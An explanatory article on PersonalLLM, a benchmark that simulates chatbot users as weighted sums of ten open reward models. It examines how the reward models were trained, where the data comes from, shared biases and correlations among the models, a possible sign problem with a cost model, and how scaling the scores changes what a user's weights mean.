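# Simulating users by weighting reward models, and how realistic the simulated populations are

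## What a simulated user is and why researchers build them

Personalised chatbots adapt their answers to the person asking. To test a method of adapting, researchers need many users with different tastes who can judge responses on demand. Asking real people is slow and expensive, so much of this research uses simulated users instead. A simulated user is a preference function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, which is higher when the user likes the response better. *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built at Columbia University, creates such functions by adding up the scores of existing reward models, with a different set of weights for each user.

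### How a reward model learns from comparisons

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number for how good the response is. Developers use it to train chatbots. The chatbot writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the chatbot towards responses that score well. The reward model learns to score from people's comparisons of answers, because people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write down what makes an answer good.

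*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairs. The researchers then removed the final layer of a language model (the part that turns its internal state into words) and trained the model to give each response a single number, with the preferred response in each pair getting the higher one.

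The Bradley–Terry model defines what "fitted" means. It makes the chance that a person prefers response $y$ to response $y'$ a logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}$$

Suppose a reward model gives one response 2.0 and another 0.9. The formula turns the difference of 1.1 into a probability of 0.75, so three people in four should pick the first response. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 102.0 and 100.9 would give the same probability. The penalty for each labelled pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice. Here it is 0.29 if the labeller picked the first response and 1.39 if the labeller picked the second. Training lowers the total penalty over all pairs.

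### One standard for everybody

The formula doesn't identify the labeller. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) spells out the usual interpretation, in which the probability refers to an annotator drawn at random from a population. Say 100 people compare a short answer with a long one, and 70 choose the short one. The best-fitting difference in reward is ln(70/30), or about 0.85, in favour of the short answer. The same result could come from 70 people who always prefer the short answer and 30 who always prefer the long one, or from 100 people who are all wavering and each pick the short answer with probability 0.7. In the first case, the reward model is wrong every time about the 30 people who prefer the long answer. We can't tell the two cases apart if the labels don't record who gave them, and a chatbot trained on the result will lean towards short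 answers for everyone.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls the labeller's identity "hidden context" because it affects the labels but is not given to the reward model. In the paper's example, a college-admissions chatbot has mostly well-off customers. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. This helps the majority slightly but greatly harms the students who depend on the grant.

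With three or more responses, the ranking doesn't necessarily follow majority rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley–Terry training on pooled labels, given unlimited data and complete freedom in setting the rewards, ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a response beats another candidate. Suppose 60 people rank A over B over C, and 40 rank B over C over A. A beats each rival 60 per cent of the time, so its average is 0.6. B beats A 40 per cent of the time and C every time, so its average is 0.7. B therefore earns the highest reward, although most people prefer A. Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before training, and Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this changes the voting rule to one that counts pairwise contests won. Under that rule A ranks first, and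 40 people get their last choice. Both rules produce a single ranking for everybody.

How much disagreement this hides depends on the labels. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. If that is the rate, no single ranking can match more than about 84 per cent of individual choices (a pair that splits 84 to 16 produces agreement of 0.84² + 0.16², or 0.73). Some of the shortfall is surely due to inattention, but most of it may not be. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had labelled each pair, and found conflicting preferences on 39 per cent of pairs in one and 24 per cent in the other. In a sample of the conflicts sorted by hand, more than three quarters involved matters such as length, complexity or a vague prompt that allowed two sensible readings. Reward models trained on these datasets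 still predicted a clear winner on contested pairs, much as they did on pairs where people agreed. Training on every individual label instead of the majority vote did not fix this.

### Why personalisation needs many users

Personalisation aims to replace the single standard with a separate one for each person. The most direct way to do this would be to train a reward model for each user, but InstructGPT's reward data covered 33,000 prompts, far more than an ordinary user will ever rate. Most people give a chatbot little feedback. A new user has given none, and an existing user's past feedback helps little when they turn to a new topic. Designers of recommender systems call this the cold-start problem. It is harder to solve for chatbots, because a film service has a fixed catalogue that thousands of viewers have rated, while a chatbot generates text that nobody has seen.

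The obvious remedy is to find earlier users whose choices resemble the newcomer's few choices, and use what they liked as a guide. Developing such a method requires data from many earlier users with reasonably long histories. In one experiment, Zollo and colleagues gave each of 1,000 test users a history of five prompts and looked for similar people among 10,000 earlier users, each with a history of 50 prompts. The earlier users' histories alone comprise half a million judgments, in each of which a user picks the best and worst of eight responses.

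### Where the users come from

For the human dataset presented in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries. Participants completed a survey about themselves and how they wanted a chatbot to behave, then had about six conversations each, some on any subject they liked and others on their values or a controversial issue. Up to four of 21 chatbots answered the opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a sliding scale. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations, each linked to the participant's profile. The sample still leans towards white, Western and educated people, and everyone in it wrote in English. Participants also wrote their own prompts, so two people seldom rated the same responses, which would be the clearest way to see how their tastes differ.

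The Community Alignment dataset, from a team largely at Meta, fixes part of this problem. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) first surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who chose among responses written to reflect different values. Chatbots' answers varied much less than people's preferences, and 21 chatbots, answering in English, matched only 41 per cent of the preferences in the survey. Similar answers are a problem for data collection, because a grieving person who wants religious comfort cannot express that preference if all four responses on offer are secular. The team therefore had a model write several deliberately different responses at once for the dataset. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators. The median annotator held 26 conversations, against 6 in PRISM, and at least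 ten people judged each of 2,582 shared prompts.

Even this is less than half of the half-million judgements in the Columbia experiment, but size is probably the smaller problem. PRISM took a month to collect, and at £9 an hour for about 70 minutes, the participants' pay comes to roughly £16,000, which a research group can afford once. But every change to a personalisation method produces new responses that nobody has rated, so the same people have to come back to judge them. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 of the original 1,500 participants returned two years later, and each spent most of an hour comparing four models. A developer who wants to try forty variants before the summer cannot repeat this for each one. Zollo and colleagues accept human judgement as the gold standard and argue only that it is impractical to obtain throughout development.

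Persona prompting is the cheapest substitute. The researcher gives a language model a description of a person (a retired nurse in a small town who dislikes jargon, say) and asks which response that person would prefer. Descriptions cost almost nothing to produce, so researchers can create them in very large numbers. *MatrAIx* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) assembled 8.3 billion persona records built on 1,290 attributes and released about a million of them. Its agents correctly displayed or held back an assigned trait in 366 of 400 controlled trials. This shows that they follow descriptions well, but not that they choose as a real retired nurse would, and Li and colleagues warn that plausible answers do not establish human-like behaviour. In PRISM-X, a model playing the actual participants predicted their individual judgements far less well than the participants' own consistency would allow.

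Weighted reward models dispense with the description. For user $i$, the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$ is

$$R_i(x, y) = \sum_{b=1}^{B} w_{i,b}\, RM_b(x, y)$$

where $RM_1$ to $RM_B$ are the base reward models, the existing models whose scores go into the sum, and the list of numbers $w_{i,1}$ to $w_{i,B}$ is the user's weight vector. Suppose there are two base models. One gives response A a score of 3 and response B a score of 1, and the other gives A 0 and B 2. A user with weights 0.8 and 0.2 scores A at 2.4 and B at 1.2, and so prefers A. With the weights swapped, A gets 0.6 and B gets 1.8. These two users have no age, job or country, only different numbers. And because the base models are programs, they can score a response written a minute ago, which stored human ratings cannot do.

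PersonalLLM turned this idea into a public benchmark. Thomas Zollo, Andrew Siah and three Columbia colleagues released it in 2024 and published it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. It contains 10,402 open-ended prompts, each with eight responses from chatbots that were strong at the time, and scores for those responses from ten open-source reward models. Each simulated user is a set of weights on the reward models, drawn at random from a Dirichlet distribution, so researchers can create as many users as an experiment needs. The method is somewhat odd because it builds individuals by mixing reward models, each of which normally reflects the pooled preferences of many people. Zollo and colleagues were betting that reward models that agree on which answers are good or bad would disagree about how to rank eight good ones.

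### Diversity, resemblance and usefulness

A simulated population can be diverse without being realistic. Researchers can measure its diversity without human data by counting how often its members pick different responses, but functions that scored responses at random would also do very well on this measure. Establishing whether the members differ in the way people do is much harder and requires human judgements for comparison. Extra diversity can even make a population less realistic, because on a prompt where nearly all people agree, a realistic set of users would agree as well.

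Simulated users may not need to resemble real people to be useful. A benchmark is useful if the method that performs best on simulated users also performs best on real ones, even when no simulated user is like any particular person. Li and colleagues similarly defend their personas by arguing that an imperfect but varied population can still expose failures before a product reaches the public. Zollo and colleagues disclaim any "high-fidelity depiction of human behavior" and compare their benchmark, PersonalLLM, to ImageNet, the image collection on which computer vision made much of its progress even though telling 120 dog breeds apart is not a very realistic task. The comparison is a little generous, because ImageNet's photographs show real dogs and only the task is artificial, whereas PersonalLLM uses a formula to generate the judgements themselves.

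## The responses and the ten reward models

A weighted sum can only rank the responses it receives, and only by standards the base reward models already reflect. The choice of prompts, responses and reward models therefore limits the users PersonalLLM can simulate, whatever weights a researcher draws.

### Where the prompts come from

Zollo and colleagues gathered 37,919 prompts from Anthropic's two helpfulness datasets, Nvidia's HelpSteer dataset and *RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark for reward models. They dropped prompts longer than 2,400 characters, because most reward models accept only a limited amount of text, and drew 10,402 of the rest at random. They set aside 1,000 of these for testing.

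Anthropic's two sets supply 8,117 of the prompts (4,797 and 3,320), or 78 per cent. HelpSteer supplies 1,290 (12 per cent) and RewardBench the remaining 995. So the simulated users mostly judge answers to requests that Anthropic collected by 2022 to train a helpful assistant. Zollo and colleagues picked these sources to get open-ended requests, but they filtered individual prompts only by length, and nobody checked whether people would disagree about a given prompt.

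The RewardBench prompts include 65 from a set that tests whether a model refuses too readily. The questions in this set sound dangerous but aren't, such as how to kill a Python process. PersonalLLM keeps the prompts but replaces the answers that came with them.

### Eight good answers to each prompt

Eight language models answered every prompt: GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo from OpenAI, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet from Anthropic, Gemini 1.5 Pro from Google, Command R+ from Cohere, Llama 3 70B from Meta, and Mixtral 8x22B from Mistral. All ranked near the top in 2024, and their makers have since replaced them.

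Zollo and colleagues wanted answers of similar quality because a large gap in quality hides differences in taste. They give the example of a user asking what to try in Italy. In an ordinary preference dataset, one answer might recommend the Great Wall of China and add that the user is too weak to climb it. Nearly everyone would reject that answer, so the choice reveals little about the person choosing. If the answers are pizza in Naples, shopping in Milan and history at the Colosseum, the choice depends on the person's tastes.

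They also wanted the answers to differ in ways that matter to people, such as political viewpoint and culture, but it is less clear that they achieved this. They took whatever the eight models wrote without asking for different viewpoints, and the Community Alignment team found that ordinary chatbots' answers vary much less than people's preferences do. The answers, which nobody inspected by hand, may also differ in unintended ways, because the limit of 512 tokens (very roughly 400 words) would sometimes have cut off a model that tends to write at length in the middle of a sentence.

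The method then depends on Zollo and colleagues' hypothesis that reward models will disagree about good answers even if they agree on which answers are good. To see why this is plausible, split each score into a part that all reward models share and a part peculiar to one of them:

$$RM_b(x, y) = q(x, y) + e_b(x, y)$$

Here $q$ is the quality that every reward model measures, and $e_b$ is whatever else affects the score of model $b$. Suppose that $e_b$ differs between two responses by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1, independently for each model. If the responses differ by 3 in $q$, a reward model will rank the one with lower $q$ higher about once in 740 cases. If they differ by only 0.2, it will do so 42 per cent of the time, and all ten models will agree on fewer than one pair in 200.

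But the calculation gives the same result whether the part peculiar to each model is a real preference, such as a liking for plain language learned from labellers who share it, or pure error. Zollo and colleagues did find that the ten models disagree about good answers. This supports the hypothesis, but it doesn't show that the models disagree in the way people do.

It is also hard to make quality equal. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, built 2,830 pairs of answers that were meant to differ only in how well they suited one user. A language model wrote one answer to satisfy that user's known requirements and another to avoid them. On a scale of 1 to 5, human annotators gave the suitable answers about 4.9 for personal fit and the others about 1.5, while both kinds averaged above 4 for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. Ma and colleagues then tested how often reward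 models picked the suitable answer with no information about the user. If personal fit had been the only difference, the models should have been right about half the time. Most were right 60 to 75 per cent of the time, and the best result was 75.94 per cent.

Ma and colleagues attribute this to an overlap between what these users wanted and what people want in general. The annotators' ratings support this explanation, since they also rated the unsuitable answers about half a point lower for helpfulness. The gap in general quality is probably wider here than among PersonalLLM's eight answers, because half of these answers were designed to leave out what the asker wanted. Still, reward models seem to be good at detecting whatever difference remains, and they will tend to agree where they find one.

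### Ten reward models from a few makers

The ten base reward models come from six accounts on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

| Account | Reward models | Underlying language model |
|---|---|---|
| weqweasdas | RM-Gemma-2B, RM-Gemma-7B, RM-Mistral-7B | Gemma (Google), Mistral |
| OpenAssistant | oasst-rm-2-pythia-6.9b, oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b, reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2 | Pythia (EleutherAI), DeBERTa (Microsoft) |
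| hendrydong | Mistral-RM-for-RAFT-GSHF-v0 | Mistral |
| sfairXC | FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | Llama 3 (Meta) |
| Ray2333 | reward-model-Mistral-7B-instruct-Unified-Feedback | Mistral |
| PKU-Alignment | beaver-7b-v1.0-cost | LLaMA (Meta), via Alpaca |

The six accounts are not all independent of one another. Zollo and colleagues cite Hanze Dong, Wei Xiong and others' paper on a training method called RAFT as the source of the sfairXC model, and the hendrydong model has RAFT in its name. If weqweasdas is Xiong's account, as seems likely, then five of the ten models come from one small group of researchers and three more from OpenAssistant, a volunteer project. PersonalLLM draws its weights without favouring any model, so this group's models would receive half the total weight on average.

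The training data probably overlap too. Zollo and colleagues name the models but do not describe their training data. The Ray2333 model is named after Unified Feedback, which merges about 850,000 comparisons from public datasets, including Anthropic's. Developers of open reward models had only a handful of large public datasets at the time, so they very likely trained several of the other models on some of the same comparisons. Some models may even have been trained on the Anthropic prompts that make up most of the benchmark, though with different answers. The clearest exception is the PKU-Alignment model, which has its own safety dataset.

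Counting ten separate reward models therefore overstates their variety. They come from four groups of makers and five families of language model (Mistral, Gemma, Llama, Pythia and DeBERTa), and the families matter more than one might expect.

Zollo and colleagues say they chose models "with strong performance on RewardBench", but give no scores. RewardBench gives a reward model a prompt and two answers, one known to be better, and counts how often the better answer gets the higher score. The prompts cover chat, reasoning and safety, and guessing would earn 50 per cent. Other models soon outscored the ten. *HelpSteer2-Preference* describes a model that scored 94.1, the highest of more than 140 reward models on 1 October 2024. In January 2025 Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, picked nine reward models from the top twenty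 and the best of the very small ones, and none of PersonalLLM's ten is among them. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, have since introduced a harder version of the test, and report that models score about 20 points lower on it on average.

Replacing the ten reward models with the current leaders on RewardBench would not necessarily improve the simulation. Christian and colleagues found that closeness on that leaderboard was by far the best predictor of how similarly two reward models score. Ten top-ranked models might therefore agree more than ten models spread across the leaderboard. Weaker models do add diversity, but some of it comes from their mistakes.

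### The cost model

The PKU-Alignment model is unusual in the group because its makers call it a cost model. It is part of Safe RLHF, a method that trains a chatbot to score high on a reward model for helpfulness and low on the cost model. In Safe RLHF, a high score from the cost model means a more harmful answer, but PersonalLLM's formula treats a high score as a sign that the user likes the answer.

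PKU-Alignment's *Beaver's Cost Model*, the page that accompanies the download, describes a model that helps a chatbot become "more safe and harmless" but does not specify whether a higher score means more harm or less. In the page's example, the user types "hello", the chatbot offers to help, and the score is −10.75. This looks like a low cost because the reply is harmless, but the page gives no score for a harmful answer that would confirm it.

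The cost model's RewardBench results, reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms, are a better clue. The model scored refusals above dangerous answers in 97 per cent of cases and above offensive answers in every case. A score that rises with harm would have ranked the refusals lower. The most likely explanation is that RewardBench's maintainers reversed the sign before counting, although the results alone do not prove it.

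Zollo and colleagues may also have reversed the sign, but their paper leaves this unclear. It adds the cost model to the other nine under the same formula and never mentions a change of sign. Reversing the sign makes a large difference for a user who puts a lot of weight on the cost model. Suppose a careful answer has a cost of −6 and a more harmful one has a cost of −2, and a second reward model scores them 2 and 1. A user with a weight of 0.8 on the cost model and 0.2 on the other scores the careful answer at −4.4 and the harmful one at −1.4, and so picks the harmful one. With the sign reversed, the totals are 5.2 and 1.8, so the user picks the careful answer.

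By symmetry, the cost model carries the largest weight for about one simulated user in ten. These users lean towards the more harmful answers, where the eight differ in harm, if Zollo and colleagues left the model's sign unchanged, and are merely very cautious if they reversed it. On RewardBench's questions that sound dangerous but aren't, such as how to kill a Python process, the cost model chose the helpful answer over the refusal 28 per cent of the time, so a user governed by it would usually prefer the refusal.

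The same RewardBench results show that the cost model picks the correct solution to a mathematics problem only 30 per cent of the time, and does worse than chance on four sets of trick questions about following instructions. These results are hard to reconcile with strong performance, and also hard to interpret as a user's taste. Some people certainly want a cautious chatbot, and perhaps some want a reckless one, but people who like caution do not generally prefer incorrect solutions. On most of PersonalLLM's prompts, the eight answers come from well-behaved chatbots and are harmless, so the model has little harm to detect, and nobody has established what its ranking depends on there.

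A diversity measure would not detect a base reward model whose scores have the wrong sign. Reversing the sign changes which answers that model's users prefer, and it would probably make them differ more from other users.

Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes a smaller technical problem involving the same cost model. A user reported that RewardBench's software gave the model different results depending on how many answers the software processed at once. Zollo and colleagues, who knew of this problem, scored each answer individually and checked that repeated scoring gave the same results.

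### What the disagreements come from

Even with every sign correct, a more basic doubt about the ten models remains, because each has already averaged over its labellers. Suppose two developers each hire labellers from the same population, in which most people prefer short answers. Both reward models will favour short answers, and so will every user made by weighting the two. The two models will still differ somewhat, because their developers started from different language models, used different prompts and trained for different lengths of time. Users made with different weights will therefore differ because of those engineering choices, rather than because people have different preferences.

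The labellers differ in some cases. For example, OpenAssistant's volunteers and the people who labelled PKU-Alignment's safety data were different groups doing different tasks, which may explain some of the difference between their reward models. This doesn't show how much of the disagreement between reward models comes from people and how much comes from everything else.

Christian and colleagues give the most detailed account of how open reward models disagree. They gave their ten models the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Gemma has about 256,000 and Llama 3 about 128,000. They also compared these scores with human judgements from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. More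 than 12,000 visitors had made 1.8 million choices among over 7,000 people, objects and ideas.

Rankings from two reward models had an average Kendall correlation of 0.55, on a scale from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. This means that two models put about 78 per cent of pairs in the same order. The average correlation between a reward model and the human ranking was 0.29, or about 65 per cent of pairs, and the highest was 0.39. The reward models therefore agreed with one another a good deal more than any of them agreed with people. If PersonalLLM's ten behave similarly, a population made by mixing them will have preferences that vary around a shared average, and that average will be some way from the human one.

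The comparison is limited because the visitors were not a representative sample, they saw pictures, and the website publishes only one pooled ranking, which cannot show how much individuals differed. The specific disagreements may be more informative. Five of the ten reward models ranked "Unconditional love" first, which plenty of people might do. One ranked "Sports bra" first and another *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a book about mathematics and minds. A simulated user with most of its weight on either model would share that favourite, and it seems unlikely that either result reflects what a group of labellers valued. On average, the models ranked "Black people" about 6,600th, against 203rd in the human ranking. Christian and colleagues suspect that this is a side effect of training reward models to avoid offence. Any fault that all the base models share would also appear in every simulated user,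 whatever the weights.

Some of the disagreement between the reward models comes from the language models they were built on, before any training on preference labels. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) gave the same ten models 54 versions of the question and compared how they ranked two groups of words that psychologists use to study values. Agency words, such as "success" and "freedom", concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships. Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, while the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The difference was medium-sized by the usual statistical standards. It appeared even between two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same comparisons. The Llama version's top answers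 were variations of "Freedom", and the Gemma version's were variations of "Love".

The team traced this back to the language models. The difference between the log probabilities that two language models give an answer can serve as a reward function in its own right:

$$r(x, y) = \log \pi_{\text{Llama}}(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{Gemma}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Up to a constant and a change of scale, this is the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama if a developer trained Gemma on it. The raw difference is erratic for strings that neither model would write, so the team multiplied it by the average of the two probabilities. They then compared 21 pairs of Llama and Gemma models of various sizes, and "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in every pair. These were all chatbot versions, which had received further training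 after learning to predict text. The team also found the same split between agency and communion words in the log probabilities of a small Llama and a small Gemma without that further training.

To test whether comparisons could remove the difference, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on a small Llama and a small Gemma, using identical data and settings. The gap between the two shrank early in training and then stayed roughly constant for the remaining two thirds. Training on more data narrowed the gap, and about 100,000 comparisons removed most of it. When they added Qwen, a family of language models from Alibaba, its gap with the other two persisted even with that many comparisons. Two existing reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons still differed strikingly, possibly because their developers had used a method that deliberately preserves more of the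 original language model.

The underlying language model may not explain most of the disagreement, though. In the 2025 study, it accounted on its own for about a quarter of the variation in similarity between reward models, and for much less once Christian and colleagues allowed for leaderboard position. The two effects are difficult to separate because the three highest-ranked models in the sample all used the largest Gemma. These experiments also rely on very short answers, whereas PersonalLLM's run to hundreds of words. The only evidence that the patterns carry over comes from a search for high-scoring longer strings. PersonalLLM includes two reward models built on an earlier Gemma, one on Llama 3 and one on the original LLaMA, so they probably inherited some differences of this kind, but nobody has measured how large those differences are.

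The origin of a difference between reward models matters because a person's values go together with their other tastes, while a reward model's values go together with whatever else came with Llama or Gemma. A simulated population that varies over freedom and love may still capture one human difference by accident, since people differ over these values and wrote the text that language models learn from. Christian and colleagues kept the labels fixed and changed the language model. Keeping the language model fixed and changing the labellers would show how much of the disagreement comes from people.

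## Adding the scores: what a weight means

A simulated user multiplies each reward model's score by a weight, adds up the results, and picks the response with the highest total. PersonalLLM's weights are never negative and add up to one, but they can be read as shares of influence only if the models' scores vary by similar amounts. In that case, a user with a weight of 0.8 on one model and 0.2 on another follows the first four times as closely as the second.

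### What cancels and what doesn't

To see which of two responses user $i$ prefers, subtract one total, $R_i$, from the other:

$$R_i(x, y) - R_i(x, y') = \sum_{b=1}^{B} w_{i,b}\,\bigl(RM_b(x, y) - RM_b(x, y')\bigr)$$

Here $w_{i,b}$ is the user's weight on model $b$, and $RM_b$ is that model's score. Only differences between scores affect the user's choice. If a developer adds 100 to every score from one model, all answers gain the same amount and no user changes their choice. The added amount can vary from prompt to prompt, as long as it is the same for all answers to one prompt. We therefore can't infer a model's influence on a user from a single score, such as the −10.75 that PKU-Alignment's cost model gives to a friendly greeting.

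Bradley–Terry training leaves this constant free, so it doesn't determine whether answers to one prompt should score higher than answers to another.

Changing the scale of one model's scores can change how a user ranks answers. If the developer multiplies the scores by 10, the effect is the same as making that model's weight ten times larger and leaving the other weights alone. The model's own ranking of any set of answers stays the same, as does the ranking of a user with all their weight on that model.

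### Weight times spread

Suppose model P scores three responses between 0 and 1, and model Q scores them between 2 and 10. A user gives P a weight of 0.8 and Q a weight of 0.2.

| Response | Model P | Model Q | User's total | Total after standardising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.73 |
| B | 0.5 | 6 | 1.6 | 0.00 |
| C | 0.0 | 10 | 2.0 | −0.73 |

The user picks C, which P ranks last, although P has four fifths of the weight. Standardising a model's scores means subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. P's scores then become 1.22, 0 and −1.22, and Q's become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. With the same weights, the user now picks A.

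Before standardising, P's scores had a standard deviation of 0.41 and Q's had one of 3.27. Multiplying each by its weight gives 0.33 for P and 0.65 for Q, so Q has two thirds of the influence. More generally, if $s_b$ is the standard deviation of model $b$'s scores across the answers to a prompt, the model's share of the influence is roughly

$$v_{i,b} = \frac{w_{i,b}\, s_b}{\sum_{j} w_{i,j}\, s_j}$$

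In this example, the user chooses A only when P has more than 0.89 of the weight. If a researcher created a population by drawing the weight on P uniformly between 0 and 1, eight users in nine would agree with Q, even though the researcher had treated the two models identically.

The same thing can happen with ten models. If the scores of nine models have a standard deviation of 1 and those of the tenth have a standard deviation of 5, a user who weights all ten equally gives the tenth model 36 per cent of the influence instead of 10 per cent.

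Models whose scores have equal spreads can still have unequal influence, because similar models reinforce one another. Suppose all ten models have a standard deviation of 1 and a weight of 0.1. If five of them score answers identically, together they contribute a standard deviation of 0.5. If the other five models' scores are uncorrelated, they partly cancel and together contribute only 0.22. Five of PersonalLLM's ten models probably come from one small group of researchers, so this effect could matter as much as differences in scale. Standardising each model separately would not correct it.

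### What a large difference means

Adding the scores as they are is reasonable because the Bradley–Terry model gives differences in reward a common unit, the logarithm of the odds that a labeller prefers one response to the other. P's difference of 1.0 means that 73 per cent of labellers would choose A over C, and Q's difference of 8 means that 99.97 per cent would choose C. The weighted sum averages the two models' log odds, which is a standard way to combine forecasts, and a confident forecast ought to count for more than a hesitant one. The user's total is 0.8 higher for C, which corresponds to a 69 per cent chance that the user chooses C.

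The odds measure how many people agree, not how much they care. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without a spelling mistake, but few people mind one very much. People may split evenly over whether a condolence message should mention God, and many of them will feel strongly about it. A well-trained reward model would give a large score difference in the first case and almost none in the second, so a user simulated from raw scores would pay more attention to spelling than to whether the message mentions God.

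The other difficulty is that the models share a unit only if their probabilities are accurate. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that reward models predict a clear winner even on pairs that divide people, so their score differences are often too large. The size of this error can depend on the training data. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) measures it with the expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's predicted probabilities and how often its predictions come true. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model had an error of 1.6 percentage points on PersonalLLM's simulated users, 8.4 on PRISM's real participants, and between 11.6 and 13.5 on human judgements of summaries of Reddit posts.

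The method in that work reduces a predicted difference when the prediction is uncertain. This cut the error by 39 per cent on PersonalLLM and 68 per cent on PRISM, but slightly increased it on the Reddit summaries with the larger of two training sets. The experiments tested models trained for personalisation, not PersonalLLM's ten base models, but they are a reason to doubt that a difference of 1.0 means the same thing in any two reward models.

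### Putting the scores on one scale

A researcher can rescale the scores in several ways before adding them. To compare these methods, we return to P and Q and include a fourth response, D, which is garbled. P scores it −9 and Q scores it 6. No version of the user picks D, but including it sometimes changes which of the other three responses they pick.

| Treatment of the scores | Weight on P needed to pick A over C | Choice among A, B and C (weights 0.8 and 0.2) | Choice once D is present |
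|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | C | C |
| Standardised over the dataset | 0.50 | A | A |
| Standardised within the prompt | 0.50 | A | C |
| Ranks | 0.50 | A | A |
| Win probabilities | 0.74 | A | C |

The weights in the first column of numbers are for the original three responses. The second row assumes that both models' scores vary as much over the whole dataset as they do over A, B and C.

**Standardising over the dataset** uses one mean and one standard deviation per model, calculated from all its scores. The result for one response doesn't depend on the other responses it is compared with, so adding D has no effect. But the standard deviation includes variation between prompts, which never affects a choice. For example, two models' scores might both have a standard deviation of 1 among the answers to any one prompt. The first model's average is the same on every prompt, while the second's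 varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 3, perhaps because it scores all answers to dangerous questions low. The second model's overall standard deviation is about 3.2, and dividing by that leaves it with less than a third of the first model's influence, although the two were equal before. The remedy is to subtract each prompt's average first, then divide by the model's typical standard deviation within a prompt.

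**Standardising within the prompt** calculates a new mean and standard deviation for every set of answers. Each model then has the same spread on every prompt, even where its original scores barely differed. This suits PKU-Alignment's cost model poorly, because when no answer is harmful, the noise in its scores would have as much influence as a real difference between a safe answer and a dangerous one. Each score also depends on the other answers in the set. D's very low score raises P's standard deviation from 0.41 to 4.13, which shrinks the gap between A and C on P to almost nothing, and the user switches to C.

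**Ranks** discard the scores and keep only the order. For example, each response can earn one point from a model for every rival it beats, which makes the weighted sum a weighted Borda count. Extreme scores then have no extra influence, and the model's scale doesn't matter. But a near-tie counts as much as a large gap, which is a particular problem for PersonalLLM because its responses are meant to be close in quality. Rivals can still affect the outcome, though much less easily. In the example, it would take seven responses like D to move the user from A to C.

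**Win probabilities** apply the Bradley–Terry formula to each model separately. A response's new score is its average chance of beating one of its rivals, and the user's total is the weighted average of those chances. A's average chance is 68 per cent under P and less than 1 per cent under Q. Because a probability can't exceed 1, Q loses much of its extra influence, but not all of it, since its probabilities are close to 0 and 1 while P's stay near one half. Large score gaps also become indistinguishable, since differences of 8 and 80 both give probabilities close to 1. If a model's scores are too large because of how its developer trained it, its probabilities will also be too extreme.

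A researcher with some human comparisons could correct that last fault directly by fitting one multiplier $a_b$ for each model:

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b\,(RM_b(x, y) - RM_b(x, y'))}}$$

An overconfident model would get a multiplier below 1. A model whose scores have the wrong sign would get a negative one, provided that the comparisons included the kind of answers it was built to judge. So this is the only one of these methods that might reveal whether PersonalLLM's cost model needs reversing. There are only ten numbers to estimate, so the method shouldn't need many comparisons. But it fits every model to the same pool of people, so a model that accurately reflects an unusual group would predict that pool poorly and get a small multiplier. This would weaken some of the differences that a simulated population needs.

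For PersonalLLM, the best default is probably to subtract each reward model's average score for the prompt, then divide by that model's typical spread of scores within a prompt. A weight would then roughly reflect the model's overall influence, though the model would still have more influence on prompts where its scores differ more.

### How researchers have handled scale

Zollo and colleagues define a user by the plain weighted sum and don't mention rescaling or report how widely each of the ten models' scores vary. Their code may rescale the scores before adding them, but a reader of the paper would assume that it doesn't. The data format they describe stores all ten scores for every response, so anyone can calculate the spreads, combine the scores differently, and count how many simulated users then prefer a different response.

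How much scale matters depends on how concentrated a user's weights are. If a user has 0.99 of the weight on one model and 0.01 on another, the second model's scores must vary 99 times as much to have equal influence. The concentration parameter α of the Dirichlet distribution controls how concentrated the weights are. With ten models and α at 0.001, about 96 per cent of users have at least 0.99 of their weight on a single model, and scale hardly affects which response those users pick. At 0.05, the setting Zollo and colleagues use for their personalisation experiments, only about 13 per cent of users have that much weight on one model.

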